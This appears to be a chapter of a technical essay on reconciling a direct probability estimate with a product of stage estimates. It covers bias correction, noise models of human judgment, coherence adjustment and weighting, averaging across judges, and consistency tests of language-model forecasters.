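Brown and Lindley consider two responses to the regress. The first is to hope that each higher level matters less, so that mistakes in judging the variances have only a small effect on the reconciled probability, and mistakes in judging the reliability of those variances have an even smaller one. They regard it as an open question whether this happens. The second is to accept that different judgments about the errors lead to different reconciled values, and to treat all of these values as possible answers.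 The higher-level judgments would still be useful if they narrowed the range.

A rough comparison of the two estimates' errors narrows the gap between them by an amount that depends on its original size. Suppose we know only that the direct estimate's standard deviation is between half and twice that of each stage estimate, and that the errors are independent. In the rain example, the original estimates were 0.20 and 0.32, and the reconciled value lies between 0.23 and 0.30. In the three-stage chain, the originals were 5% and 20%, and the reconciled value, calculated using log-odds, lies between 7% and 16%. Both ranges are about 40% narrower than the original gap, measured on the scale used for pooling. The first might be good enough for many decisions, but the second still leaves the risk uncertain by a factor of more than two.

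After several years of work on these methods, Freeling (1981) similarly concluded in *Alternate Theories of Belief and the Implications for Incoherence* that an inconsistent set of judgments has no unique reconciliation, and that the analyst has to ask further about how confident the person is or how much information each number contains. He came to regard sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see whether the preferred decision changes) as a vital part of the work. For the three-stage chain, that would mean checking whether the decision is the same at 7% as at 16% before spending more effort on the weights.

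## Correcting for known biases before pooling

The weights in the previous section depend on the size of each estimate's random errors, and they assume that each estimate is right on average. An estimate that tends to miss in one direction is biased. Its expected squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance. Suppose that the direct estimate and the product have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so each has a variance of 25:

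| Bias of direct estimate | Bias of product | Squared error, direct | Squared error, product | Squared error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 10 points too low | 10 points too low | 125 | 125 | 112.5 |
| None | 10 points too low | 25 | 125 | 37.5 |
| 10 points too high | 10 points too low | 125 | 125 | 12.5 |

Averaging halves the variance in every row, but it does not reduce a bias that both estimates share. When only the product is biased and the variances are equal, the average does worse than the direct estimate alone if the bias exceeds about 1.4 standard deviations, or 7 points here.

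Someone who knows the size and direction of an estimate's bias should subtract it before pooling. If they suspect a bias of about 10 points but can't tell its direction, they can add its square to the estimate's variance. In the third row, this cuts the product's weight from a half to a sixth.

### An observer who treats the judgments as evidence

Lindley and colleagues also propose an external approach, in which an observer treats a judge's stated numbers as data. The observer estimates how likely those numbers would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate their own probability.

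In the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.3, which reconcile to 0.65 (0.63 in log-odds), the observer starts at even odds and makes three assumptions:

- If the event is going to happen, the judge's underlying log-odds average 1 (a probability of 0.73), with a standard deviation of 1.
- If it is not, they average −1 (0.27), with the same standard deviation.
- Each stated number differs from the underlying one by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

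The reconciled 0.63 is 0.37 below the average for events that happen and 1.63 above the average for events that don't. Under the bell curve, that value is about 3.4 times as likely for events that happen as for events that don't, which gives odds of 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77.

The rise from 0.65 to 0.77 comes entirely from the assumptions about skill. Write μ for the judge's average log-odds when the event is going to happen (and −μ when it isn't), and τ for the standard deviation. If the reading error is small, the observer multiplies the judge's log-odds by about 2μ/τ², which here is 2. Other assumptions give very different answers from the same two numbers:

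| μ | τ | Observer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.58 |

When the multiplier 2μ/τ² equals 1, the observer adopts the judge's underlying opinion. Lindley and colleagues knew of no simple interpretation of this condition, but it amounts to assuming that the judge is calibrated, so that events the judge puts at 0.65 happen 65% of the time. A multiplier of 2 means the judge is too timid. In their most extreme case, a meteorologist always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one, so anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

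The starting point matters too. An observer who began at 10% and kept the other assumptions would end at 28%. Starting that low would be a mistake if the judge had already allowed for the event's rarity, because the observer would be counting the rarity twice.

The example assumes that the judge's stated numbers reflect the underlying opinion without bias, and Lindley and colleagues leave bias to a later generalisation. The simplest kind of bias is easy to include. If the judge's statements overstate the event's log-odds by 0.4, the observer first subtracts 0.4 from 0.63 and then arrives at 0.61 instead of 0.77.

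It is much harder to find out how a judge behaves both when the event happens and when it doesn't. A hospital could collect the probabilities that a doctor gave to appendicitis in patients who had it and in patients who didn't. The two sets might not mirror each other, since appendicitis may be easier to recognise than other causes of pain. Lindley and colleagues admit that nobody had yet shown that people could supply this information for non-trivial problems. For an unprecedented catastrophe, there are no cases in which the event happened. The alternative is to use a general theory of how people's probability estimates become distorted.

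### Two models of distorted judgment

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts set out one such theory, probability theory plus noise, in *Surprisingly Rational*. They suppose that people judge a probability by counting cases in memory, and that they misread each case with a small probability d. Suppose someone remembers 100 days, 20 of them wet, and d is 0.1. On average, the person recognises 18 of the wet days and mistakes 8 of the 80 dry days for wet ones, so the answer is 26%. In general, the average answer is

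stated value = (1 − 2d)p + d

where p is the answer the person would give without misreading anything. The formula leaves 0.5 alone and pulls every other value towards it, so 0.9 becomes 0.82. Although each misreading is random, averaging many answers from this person would never bring the 26% back to 20%.

Under the model, the distortion should cancel in some combinations of judgments. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should be 0. When 83 people judged pairs of weather events on a scale from 0 to 100, this sum averaged 0.7. Yet 49% of their judgments of "A and B" were higher than their judgment of one of the two events alone.

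Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, arrive at the same formula by another route. In their model, people recall or imagine a small number of cases, N, and know that so few can mislead. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut shy, which hit, would be rash to think that the next throw is certain to hit. The person therefore adds β imaginary cases of each outcome to the count. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. The average answer follows the formula above, with

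d = β / (N + 2β)

Eight cases with β = 1 give a d of 0.1, and so do two cases with β = 0.25.

Costello and Watts treat the pull towards one half as an error caused by noise, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as a sensible hedge that makes estimates from small samples more accurate, provided that β suits the question. But even a sensible hedge can distort the final estimate in a chain, because multiplying the stage estimates compounds the pull in each one.

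### What the distortion does to a chain

The next table applies the formula, with d = 0.1, to chains of six equally probable stages. "Undistorted" means the value the person would give if d were 0, which can still be wrong.

| Undistorted stage | Undistorted product | Stated stage | Product of stated stages | Stated direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 0.82 | 30% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 0.66 | 8% | 19% |
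| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.50 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.34 | 0.15% | 10% |

When each stage has a probability of 0.9, the product falls from 53% to 30%, while the direct estimate barely moves because it is already close to one half. Averaging the two gives 41%, which is less accurate than the direct estimate alone. When each stage has a probability of 0.7, one estimate is too high and the other too low, and their average of 14% is more accurate than either. When each stage has a probability of 0.3, both estimates are too high, so any average of them is also too high.

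The bias of a product therefore depends on the values of its stages. The first row fits Yudkowsky's complaint about avoiding probabilities near 1, but in the last row the same habit inflates the product. In a mixed chain, the distortion of one unlikely stage can outweigh that of several likely ones, because it multiplies a stage of 0.1 by 1.8 but a stage of 0.9 by only 0.91. With six stages of 0.9 and one of 0.1, the distorted product is within 3% of the undistorted one.

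In this table, the direct estimate is never below the product. The rain forecaster's direct estimate was below the product, at 0.20 against 0.32, so a pull towards one half doesn't explain that gap. Correcting for such a pull with d = 0.1 changes the forecaster's stage estimates from 0.4 and 0.8 to 0.375 and 0.875, and the direct estimate from 0.2 to 0.125, which widens the gap from 0.12 to 0.20.

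### Conditional and conjunctive judgments

The table also relies on the formula applying to stage estimates, which are conditional probabilities. *Surprisingly Rational* excludes conditional probabilities from its model. A later paper, *A model of conditional probability judgment*, extends the noise theory to them and reports that when people's answers are combined so that the noise should cancel, the results agree with probability theory.

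In the extended version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the person looks for cases that meet the condition, counts how many of them also include the event, and misreads the condition and the event at the same rate, d. Suppose an earlier stage occurs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the next stage follows in 90 of those and never occurs without it. With d = 0.1, the person correctly picks 90 of the 100 cases but also mistakenly picks 90 of the other 900. About 83 of these 180 seem to include the next stage, so the person estimates the conditional probability as 0.46 when it is actually 0.9.

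The Bayesian sampler gives 0.82 for the same stage because it assumes that people imagine only cases that meet the condition and then treat the question like any other. The noise model's answer looks more like the poor conditioning that Yudkowsky describes, because the earlier stage failed in half the cases this person consults.

For whole chains, the choice of model can reverse the direction of the bias. Suppose each stage can happen only after all the earlier ones, and the person checks those earlier stages as a single condition. With d still at 0.1, the two models then give these products:

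| Six stages of | Undistorted | Bayesian sampler | Noise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 30% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.004% |

Zhu and colleagues tested the noise model against the Bayesian sampler using events that usually occur together. They asked 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" weather in England, which are both fairly rare, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which are both common. The noise model predicts that four combinations involving conditional judgments will average zero for each pair. The Bayesian sampler predicts positive averages for the rare pair and negative averages for the common one. Seven of the eight averages differed reliably from zero, all in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 people, compared with 18 for the noise model.

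The advantage was smaller in other comparisons. For weather events with weaker links, the sampler fitted 52 of 84 people best, but the four combinations no longer distinguished the models. When Zhu and colleagues compared the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if people drew few samples. The evidence modestly supports using the simple formula on stage estimates, but it comes from questions about familiar weather with a single condition.

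The direct estimate may need a different correction, because both models allow a stronger pull toward 50% for combinations of events, either because people misread combinations more often or because checking two things leaves time for fewer samples. If β is 1 and the number of samples falls from eight to four, d rises from 0.1 to 0.17. For six stages that each have a probability of 0.3, this raises the direct estimate from 10% to 17%. With a single d, the noise model allows at most 50% of people to rate a combination above one of its parts, so it needs a larger d for combinations to explain cases in which most people do. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability, the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, argue from later experiments that the original model doesn't explain the fallacy adequately. It is unclear whether a direct question counts as a combination. Someone asked about "a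 catastrophe by 2070" may think of one event, while someone who hears all six stages read out probably doesn't.

### Undoing the distortion

If the simple formula holds, reversing it is easy:

p = (stated value − d) / (1 − 2d)

The correction has to come before the multiplication because the formula describes probabilities that a person states, not a product calculated from them. With d = 0.1, correcting each 0.82 gives 0.9, and the product returns to the right answer of 53%. Correcting the product of 30% instead gives 26%, which is even further from 53%.

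The next table corrects the earlier three-stage chain, with stages of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25 and a direct estimate of 20%, and then takes an equal average in log-odds:

| d | Product | Direct estimate | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 3.5% | 12.5% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 7% | 4% |

The corrected direct estimate is zero at d = 0.2 and negative for larger d. A negative probability is impossible, so either d is too large for this person or the stated number was unusually low by chance.

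The correction also magnifies random error, because dividing by 1 − 2d stretches every deviation. The standard deviation grows by a quarter when d is 0.1 and doubles when d is 0.25, so any inverse-variance weights need recalculating afterwards. Under the Bayesian sampler, the correction removes the hedge and leaves the raw share of imagined cases. Someone who imagined eight cases, none of which included the event, would say 10%, and the correction would change this to zero. Corrected estimates are right on average, but an individual one can be less accurate than the original.

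Estimating d doesn't require knowing how any event turned out. Costello and Watts use combinations in which one unit of distortion is left over, such as

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

This should be zero, but each stated probability contains one d. Two of the probabilities are added and one is subtracted, so the result averages d. In their second experiment, 66 students judged nine pairs of weather events. Four combinations of this kind averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points out of 100, which puts d at about 0.25. Two others, which should leave 2d, averaged 49 and 53. A single pair is too noisy to be useful, since individual results had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points. Averaging over all nine pairs gave more consistent figures, and people with a high d on one combination tended to have a high d on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79.

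Another method is to ask for the probability of each of several mutually exclusive events, and for the probability that any one of them happens. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a successor to Zhu and colleagues' model, the sum of the judgments for M such events should exceed the judgment for any one of them happening by (M − 1)d. If the events cover every possibility, the sum should exceed 1 by (M − 2)d.

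The two sets of judgments about causes of death in Lindley and colleagues' paper show the opposite pattern, with both totals falling short of 1 when they should have exceeded it. These answers come from only two people, and Lindley and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant subject may explain the larger shortfall. That is little reason to set the answers aside when the question is about a catastrophe, which is also an unpleasant subject.

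A record of past forecasts and outcomes would allow a more direct correction and also reveal errors that the two models leave out. The next section covers how well such corrections perform.

### Borrowing a correction from other tasks

A person who has made only one chain of estimates for an unprecedented event has no such record, and may not have answered the extra questions needed to estimate d. Any correction then has to be based on estimates from other people or on other subjects.

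One argument for borrowing is that leaving the numbers alone also assumes a value for d, which is zero. Zhu and colleagues describe the pull away from extreme probabilities as widespread, and faulty memory and small samples are not limited to questions about weather. The correlation of 0.79 suggests that d is fairly stable for each person, at least within one sitting.

But the students all answered questions about weather, so the correlation shows nothing about whether their d would carry over to another subject, and there are reasons to expect that it wouldn't. People remember thousands of days of weather, but they can only imagine a catastrophe that has never happened. Zhu and colleagues also think it natural that people draw more samples when the rewards are greater, so someone who has spent months on a question should have a smaller d than a student answering dozens of questions for course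 credit. The students' d of 0.25 can't apply to everyone, because it would correct a stated 5% to −40%.

The formula may also fail on questions about single events. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 1,451 Americans each gave 78 judgments about which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. Their probabilities for an event and its opposite did not add up to 1, although they should on average under the simple formula, which pulls both towards one half by the same amount. A model based on the mathematics of quantum theory predicted the answers better than the Bayesian sampler. Imannezhad and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-5, and its answers for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. We therefore have little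 reason to expect a correction measured on people to fit estimates from a language model.

Borrowing a correction also assumes that nobody has already corrected the estimates. A forecaster who knows that people avoid extreme probabilities may have already moved the stage estimates closer to 0 or 1, and correcting them again would make them too extreme.

It is safer to measure d on the person who gave the estimates, using questions as similar to the chain as possible. The forecaster can estimate the probabilities of A, "A and B" and "A and not B" for two developments, A and B, that bear on the event, then do the same for a dozen or more other pairs. This takes about an hour and doesn't require waiting for any outcome. If the forecaster isn't available, a range of values for d is easier to defend than a single borrowed figure. In the three-stage chain, raising d from 0 to 0.15 lowers the pooled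 estimate from 10% to 4%, so the choice of d matters about as much there as the choice of weights.

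## Tests of whether coherent adjustment improves accuracy

Moving one person's probabilities to the nearest coherent set always improves their total Brier score. This is a theorem, so an experiment that only finds an improvement adds little. Experiments are more useful for measuring the size of the improvement and testing whether a simpler method, such as averaging several people's answers, would do as well.

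### Adjusting each person's own estimates

Osherson and colleagues asked students about the weather and found that replacing their answers with the nearest coherent probabilities reliably improved accuracy, as measured by squared error. Predd and colleagues report the size of the effect for five other groups. Business students forecast stock prices, other students forecast economic indicators, two groups of basketball fans each forecast a Houston Rockets game, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 that joined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes with the second one negated.

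The table gives the average person's Brier score under four treatments. "Plain average" replaces each estimate with the mean of everyone's estimates for that event, and "adjusted together" finds a single coherent set of estimates for the whole group.

| Subject | People | Original | Each person adjusted | Plain average | Adjusted together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
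| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Adjusting each person's forecasts separately lowered the score by 9% to 19%. These are useful gains, but some of the original forecasts were very poor. Anyone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, and both the stock forecasters and the homeowners did worse than that before and after the adjustment.

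Predd and colleagues also used a measure that the theorem does not cover. They took the average probability people gave to events that happened and subtracted the average for events that didn't. Adjusting each person's estimates raised this difference in all five groups, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for housing. This is better evidence that the method does something useful. Part of the gain may come from logic alone, though, because the adjustment tends to lower "A and B" and raise "A or B" when people have misjudged them, and "or" events happen more often than "and" events.

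Adjusting a single chain of stages will probably improve accuracy less than adjustment did in these experiments. Each simple event in the experiments appeared in about five compound ones, so a careless estimate for it conflicted with several others. A chain with one direct estimate has only one constraint. Predd and colleagues also scored all 34 events together, so their results don't show whether the estimates for "A and B" improved.

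Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the adjustment on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts read about a detained person who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They were told each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% that the person belongs to each of the four tribes. Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance of the estimates from these figures.

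Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. It did not help. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.54 without the technique and 1.77 with it.

Adjusting the analysts' answers to add up to 1 cut their average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. The same adjustment cut the error of random numbers between 0 and 1 by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. It removed the excess probability but added no information about which tribe was more likely. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, slightly better than the adjusted analysts. Dividing each analyst's numbers by their total worked slightly better than the first adjustment, with an error of 0.13. But shuffling each analyst's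 numbers among the tribes then raised the error only to 0.16.

### Averaging across people

In four of the five groups that Predd and colleagues studied, a plain average of everyone's estimates was more accurate than adjusting each person's estimates separately. The exception was the stocks group, whose questions came from 30 simple events instead of 10, so each event had fewer people's estimates to average.

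Adjusting the whole group together did better still, but usually not by much. Compared with the plain average, it lowered the score by 0.041 for stocks and by 0.005 to 0.015 for the other four groups. The extra work therefore seems most worthwhile when people have judged different but related events. For such panels, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* reports "competitive forecasting gains" over rival methods.

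Joint adjustment isn't better on every measure. In four of the five groups, it produced a smaller difference than adjusting each person alone between the probabilities given to events that happened and to events that didn't. Averaging tends to pull estimates towards the middle, which improves an overconfident group's Brier score but also brings its forecasts closer together.

Averaging all 50 intelligence analysts' adjusted answers cut the error from 0.15 to 0.09. Adjustment and averaging together removed 61% of the original error. Mandel and colleagues warn against crediting all of this to the wisdom of crowds, because averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. The average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe, which is safer than most individual guesses. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes, and averaging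 random answers did not, so the analysts must have had some real information. Most of the gain came from small groups. Adding a second analyst and then a third reliably helped, but no single addition after that made a reliable difference.

### Weighting people by their coherence

Instead of treating everyone equally, an analyst can give more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. The procedure is:

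1. Ask each person for several logically related probabilities.
2. Find the nearest coherent set, and measure how far the answers moved. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
3. Turn the distance into a weight that shrinks as the distance grows. Mandel and colleagues use e^(−5 × distance), so a perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1.
4. Average the adjusted answers using these weights.

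Suppose three people judge four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Ann's answers are coherent, and she gives the first hypothesis 0.10. Ben says 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2. The adjustment subtracts 0.05 from each, which gives him a distance of 0.10 and a weight of 0.61. Cat says 0.5 four times, perhaps meaning that she doesn't know. Her answers all drop to 0.25, which gives her a distance of 0.50 and a weight of 0.08. The weighted average for the first hypothesis is 0.125, compared with 0.167 if all three count equally.

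In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues tried weights of this general kind on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. They report that weighting by either of their two measures of a person's credibility significantly improved accuracy over joint adjustment with equal weights.

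Karvetski and colleagues report a larger improvement, up to 30% over a simple average, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). Their participants were 58 psychology students who judged four statements on each of 60 topics. For example, one set asked for the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. The 30% combines the gain from adjusting each student's estimates with the gain from weighting the students by coherence.

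Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the same data to separate the effect of weighting from that of adjustment. They adjusted everyone's answers first, then compared weighted averages with equal ones. Weighting alone cut the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. This can't be subtracted from the 30%, because Karvetski and colleagues used squared error. It is also the best result from many combinations, obtained with simulated groups of 100 and weights so steep that the average depended almost entirely on the most coherent answers. The comparison also favours weighting, because when every statement is either true or false, the absolute error of an equal average is exactly the average of the individual absolute errors, so equal averaging could not reduce it.

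Some students judged the four statements on a topic one after another, while others answered questions on all the other topics before returning to the same one. Weighting worked better for the students with widely spaced questions. Collins and colleagues explain that someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will answer consistently without remembering the earlier answers, but someone who is guessing probably won't. When the questions come together, a guesser can easily make the numbers fit, so coherence reflects arithmetic or attention rather than knowledge of the moon landing.

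This may partly explain why weighting did slightly worse than equal weights with the intelligence analysts, who judged all four tribes one right after another. Mandel and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the analysts all had the information they needed, so coherence couldn't identify people who knew more.

Yet weighting did help in another task that supplied all the information, in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two fictional species of turtle. Coherence-weighted averages were usually more accurate than equally weighted ones. The right answers followed from Bayes' theorem, so people who reasoned consistently with it were also accurate. The task is relevant to chains because it included conditional probabilities. But very steep weights made the results worse in large groups, so the best weighting rule depends on the task.

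Collins and colleagues tested whether coherence on practice questions can identify good forecasters by weighting each student's answer according to the student's coherence on the other 59 topics. Accuracy improved slightly when the questions were spaced out and hardly at all when they were grouped. The wider evidence is mixed. Collins and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and 1990s that found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy, though they consider those studies too small to detect one. They also cite work showing that "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of people in a large forecasting tournament, are more coherent than other forecasters. In *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), Fan and colleagues also found a relationship between people's coherence and their accuracy, and adjustment improved accuracy in every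 comparison.

None of this helps much with a published chain of stage estimates, because a writer who multiplies the stages and adopts the product as the total will have coherent estimates regardless of what they know about the subject.

### Averaging one person's estimates

A direct estimate and a stage-by-stage product from the same person are less valuable than estimates from two people. Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000), in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*, explain why by dividing each estimate into an underlying level of confidence and a random error. Two people who have learned different things have different underlying confidence, so averaging their estimates combines their knowledge and reduces the random error. When one person answers the same question twice, the underlying confidence is the same, so averaging reduces only the random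 error. Ariely and colleagues therefore predict that averaging two people's estimates will separate true statements from false ones better than averaging two estimates from one person.

They show the gain from adding people with data from 60 Swedish students, who answered 120 questions comparing pairs of countries, such as which has the larger population:

| Number of people averaged | Average Brier score | Statements on the side of 50% that the estimate favours |
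|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.174 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.153 | – |
| 6 | 0.148 | 90% |
| 12 | 0.146 | 92% |
| 60 | 0.142 | 95% |

The last column counts statements that were true when the average was above 50% or false when it was below. Averaging three people's estimates improved the Brier score about two-thirds as much as averaging 60 people's. The students' answers were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs of students.

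Averaging helps less when the correlation between judges is higher. Ariely and colleagues cite simulations in which a single judge is on the right side of 50% a little over 70% of the time. Averaging 32 judges raises this to 93% if the correlation between pairs of judges is 0.30, but only to 84% if it is 0.60.

In another experiment, everyone had the same information. People learned how a measure of bone density differs between male and female skeletons, then estimated the probability that each skeleton in a series was male. Averaging the estimates of more people, from 1 up to 20, brought them close to the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. But it only modestly improved how well the estimates separated male from female skeletons, because nobody had evidence that the others lacked.

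A person who breaks an event into stages may think of an obstacle that the direct question didn't bring to mind. The product of the stage probabilities then reflects new information, so working through stages differs somewhat from answering the same question twice. Even so, an estimate from a second informed person will probably help more than a second estimate of one's own.

### When decomposition reduces random error

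In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derive a formula for the random error of a decomposed estimate in terms of the characteristics of its parts. They compare this error with that of a direct estimate.

A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a person wants the probability that a company makes a profit next year, and first considers whether there will be a recession. Let s be the probability of a recession, a the probability of a profit with one, and b the probability of a profit without one. The decomposed estimate is

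s × a + (1 − s) × b

If all three judgments have small, independent errors with the same variance as a direct estimate, the decomposed estimate's variance is about

s² + (1 − s)² + (a − b)²

times as large. If a recession has a 50% chance and changes the probability of a profit from 0.6 to 0.4, this factor is 0.54, so decomposition nearly halves the variance. If a recession has only a 10% chance, the factor is 0.86, because the person is nearly always relying on one of the two conditional estimates. If the recession has a 50% chance but changes the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the factor is 1.14. An error in the probability of a recession now matters so much that the direct estimate is less noisy.

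Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) tested this kind of decomposition in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by using a related event to define a series of conditional probabilities. They completed the questionnaire more than once to show how much their answers varied. The decomposed estimates were more reliable than the direct ones and more accurate, as measured by squared error.

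This is good evidence for decomposition, but not for multiplying long chains. Averaging over "recession" and "no recession" covers every route to the event, but a chain of stages can omit some, so its product may be too low even if its random error is small.

None of the experiments described here compared the accuracy of a direct estimate, a product of stage estimates and a pooled figure for the same conjunction, which is the comparison that matters most to someone holding both a direct estimate and a product. Predd and colleagues' participants estimated "A and B" directly but didn't estimate B given A, and the business students' decompositions were not chains.

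### Language models as forecasters

Language models are convenient for studying incoherence because a researcher can ask each question in a separate conversation, where the model has no record of its other answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, several of them both with and without instructions to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. Another model combined the questions into related sets.

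Ten kinds of question set each tested a different rule of probability, including the chain rule for two events and for three. A model breaks the chain rule if its direct estimate differs too much from the product of its stage estimates.

Paleka and colleagues measure each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The trader's reward for moving a price depends on the change in its logarithm, so errors near 0 or 1 cost the forecaster more. For a chain with product P and direct estimate d, the guaranteed profit works out as

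−2 × ln[√(P × d) + √((1 − P) × (1 − d))]

This is zero when P equals d. For the rain forecaster, with 0.32 and 0.20, it is 0.019. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a violation, a threshold roughly equal to the penalty for giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. For the earlier three-stage chain, with a product of 5% and a direct estimate of 20%, the penalty is 0.057. With that product, any direct estimate above about 10% would be a violation.

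Violations were common. Estimates from OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, broke the two-event rule in 41% of the sets from forecasting sites and 66% of those from news articles. They broke the three-event rule in 30% and 54%. These models are now two years old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

The more interesting finding is that models with smaller violations of the chain rule also made more accurate forecasts. The next table gives the correlation between a model's average violation and its Brier score, using the trading measure:

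| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Two-event chain | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Three-event chain | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The chain rule may be more revealing because it is harder to satisfy by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, but fails the two-event chain because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. Collins and colleagues' result for spaced questions also suggests that coherence is a better sign of knowledge when a forecaster can't easily produce it without knowledge.

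Paleka and colleagues are cautious about these correlations. They had few models to compare and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Better models may also be both more accurate and more coherent. General ability doesn't seem to explain everything, since the models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated less strongly (0.55 and 0.38) with their Brier scores. But a correlation across models can't establish that making one model more coherent would make it more accurate.

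Paleka and colleagues tested that separately with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It takes a question, generates related questions, asks a model for all the probabilities, and calculates the coherent set that gives the trader the largest guaranteed profit. It then returns the corrected probability for the original question. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, rewording a question doesn't change its probability, and an event's probability equals the weighted average of its probabilities with and without some other event. They repeated the correction up to four times.

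The model became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but its consistency on other rules and the accuracy of its forecasts did not reliably improve.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the total score. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the original question, and the improvement may have been in the answers to the related questions.

Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues did not try the correction with the chain rule. Doing so would have directly tested a familiar way of pooling estimates. For a chain, the set of probabilities that guarantees the trader the most profit gives the final event the equally weighted average, in log-odds, of the product and the direct estimate. Their data could help to show whether this average is more accurate than either estimate alone, for a language model or a person.

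### From short-term forecasts to long chains

Most of these experiments used events that resolved within months, or questions with known answers. The compound events usually had two parts and never more than three. The results could be different for a chain of six stages ending in an unprecedented event.

The experiments defined their events exactly, so any conflict between judgments was an error. If a direct estimate of a catastrophe's probability is higher than the product of the stage estimates because it includes other routes, adjusting it could remove a correct judgment, and the total score is no longer guaranteed to improve.

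Long chains also give small probabilities, and the Brier score is not very sensitive to errors in these. If an event has a true probability of 5%, a forecaster who says 10% is wrong by a factor of two but has an expected score only 0.0025 worse than one who says 5%. It would take about 300 independent events of this kind for the expected difference in their scores to reach twice its standard error. If the first forecaster said 20% instead, it would still take about 35. The improvements of 0.02 to 0.06 in Predd and colleagues' groups came from questions with much more room for error, and a method could do well on those without estimating rare events to within a factor of two.

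The benefit of averaging across people seems more likely to carry over, since it depends on people having different information and not on the length of the chain. But people who estimate the risk from AI often read the same reports and discuss them with one another, so their errors may be more correlated than those of Swedish students comparing countries, which had a correlation of 0.40.

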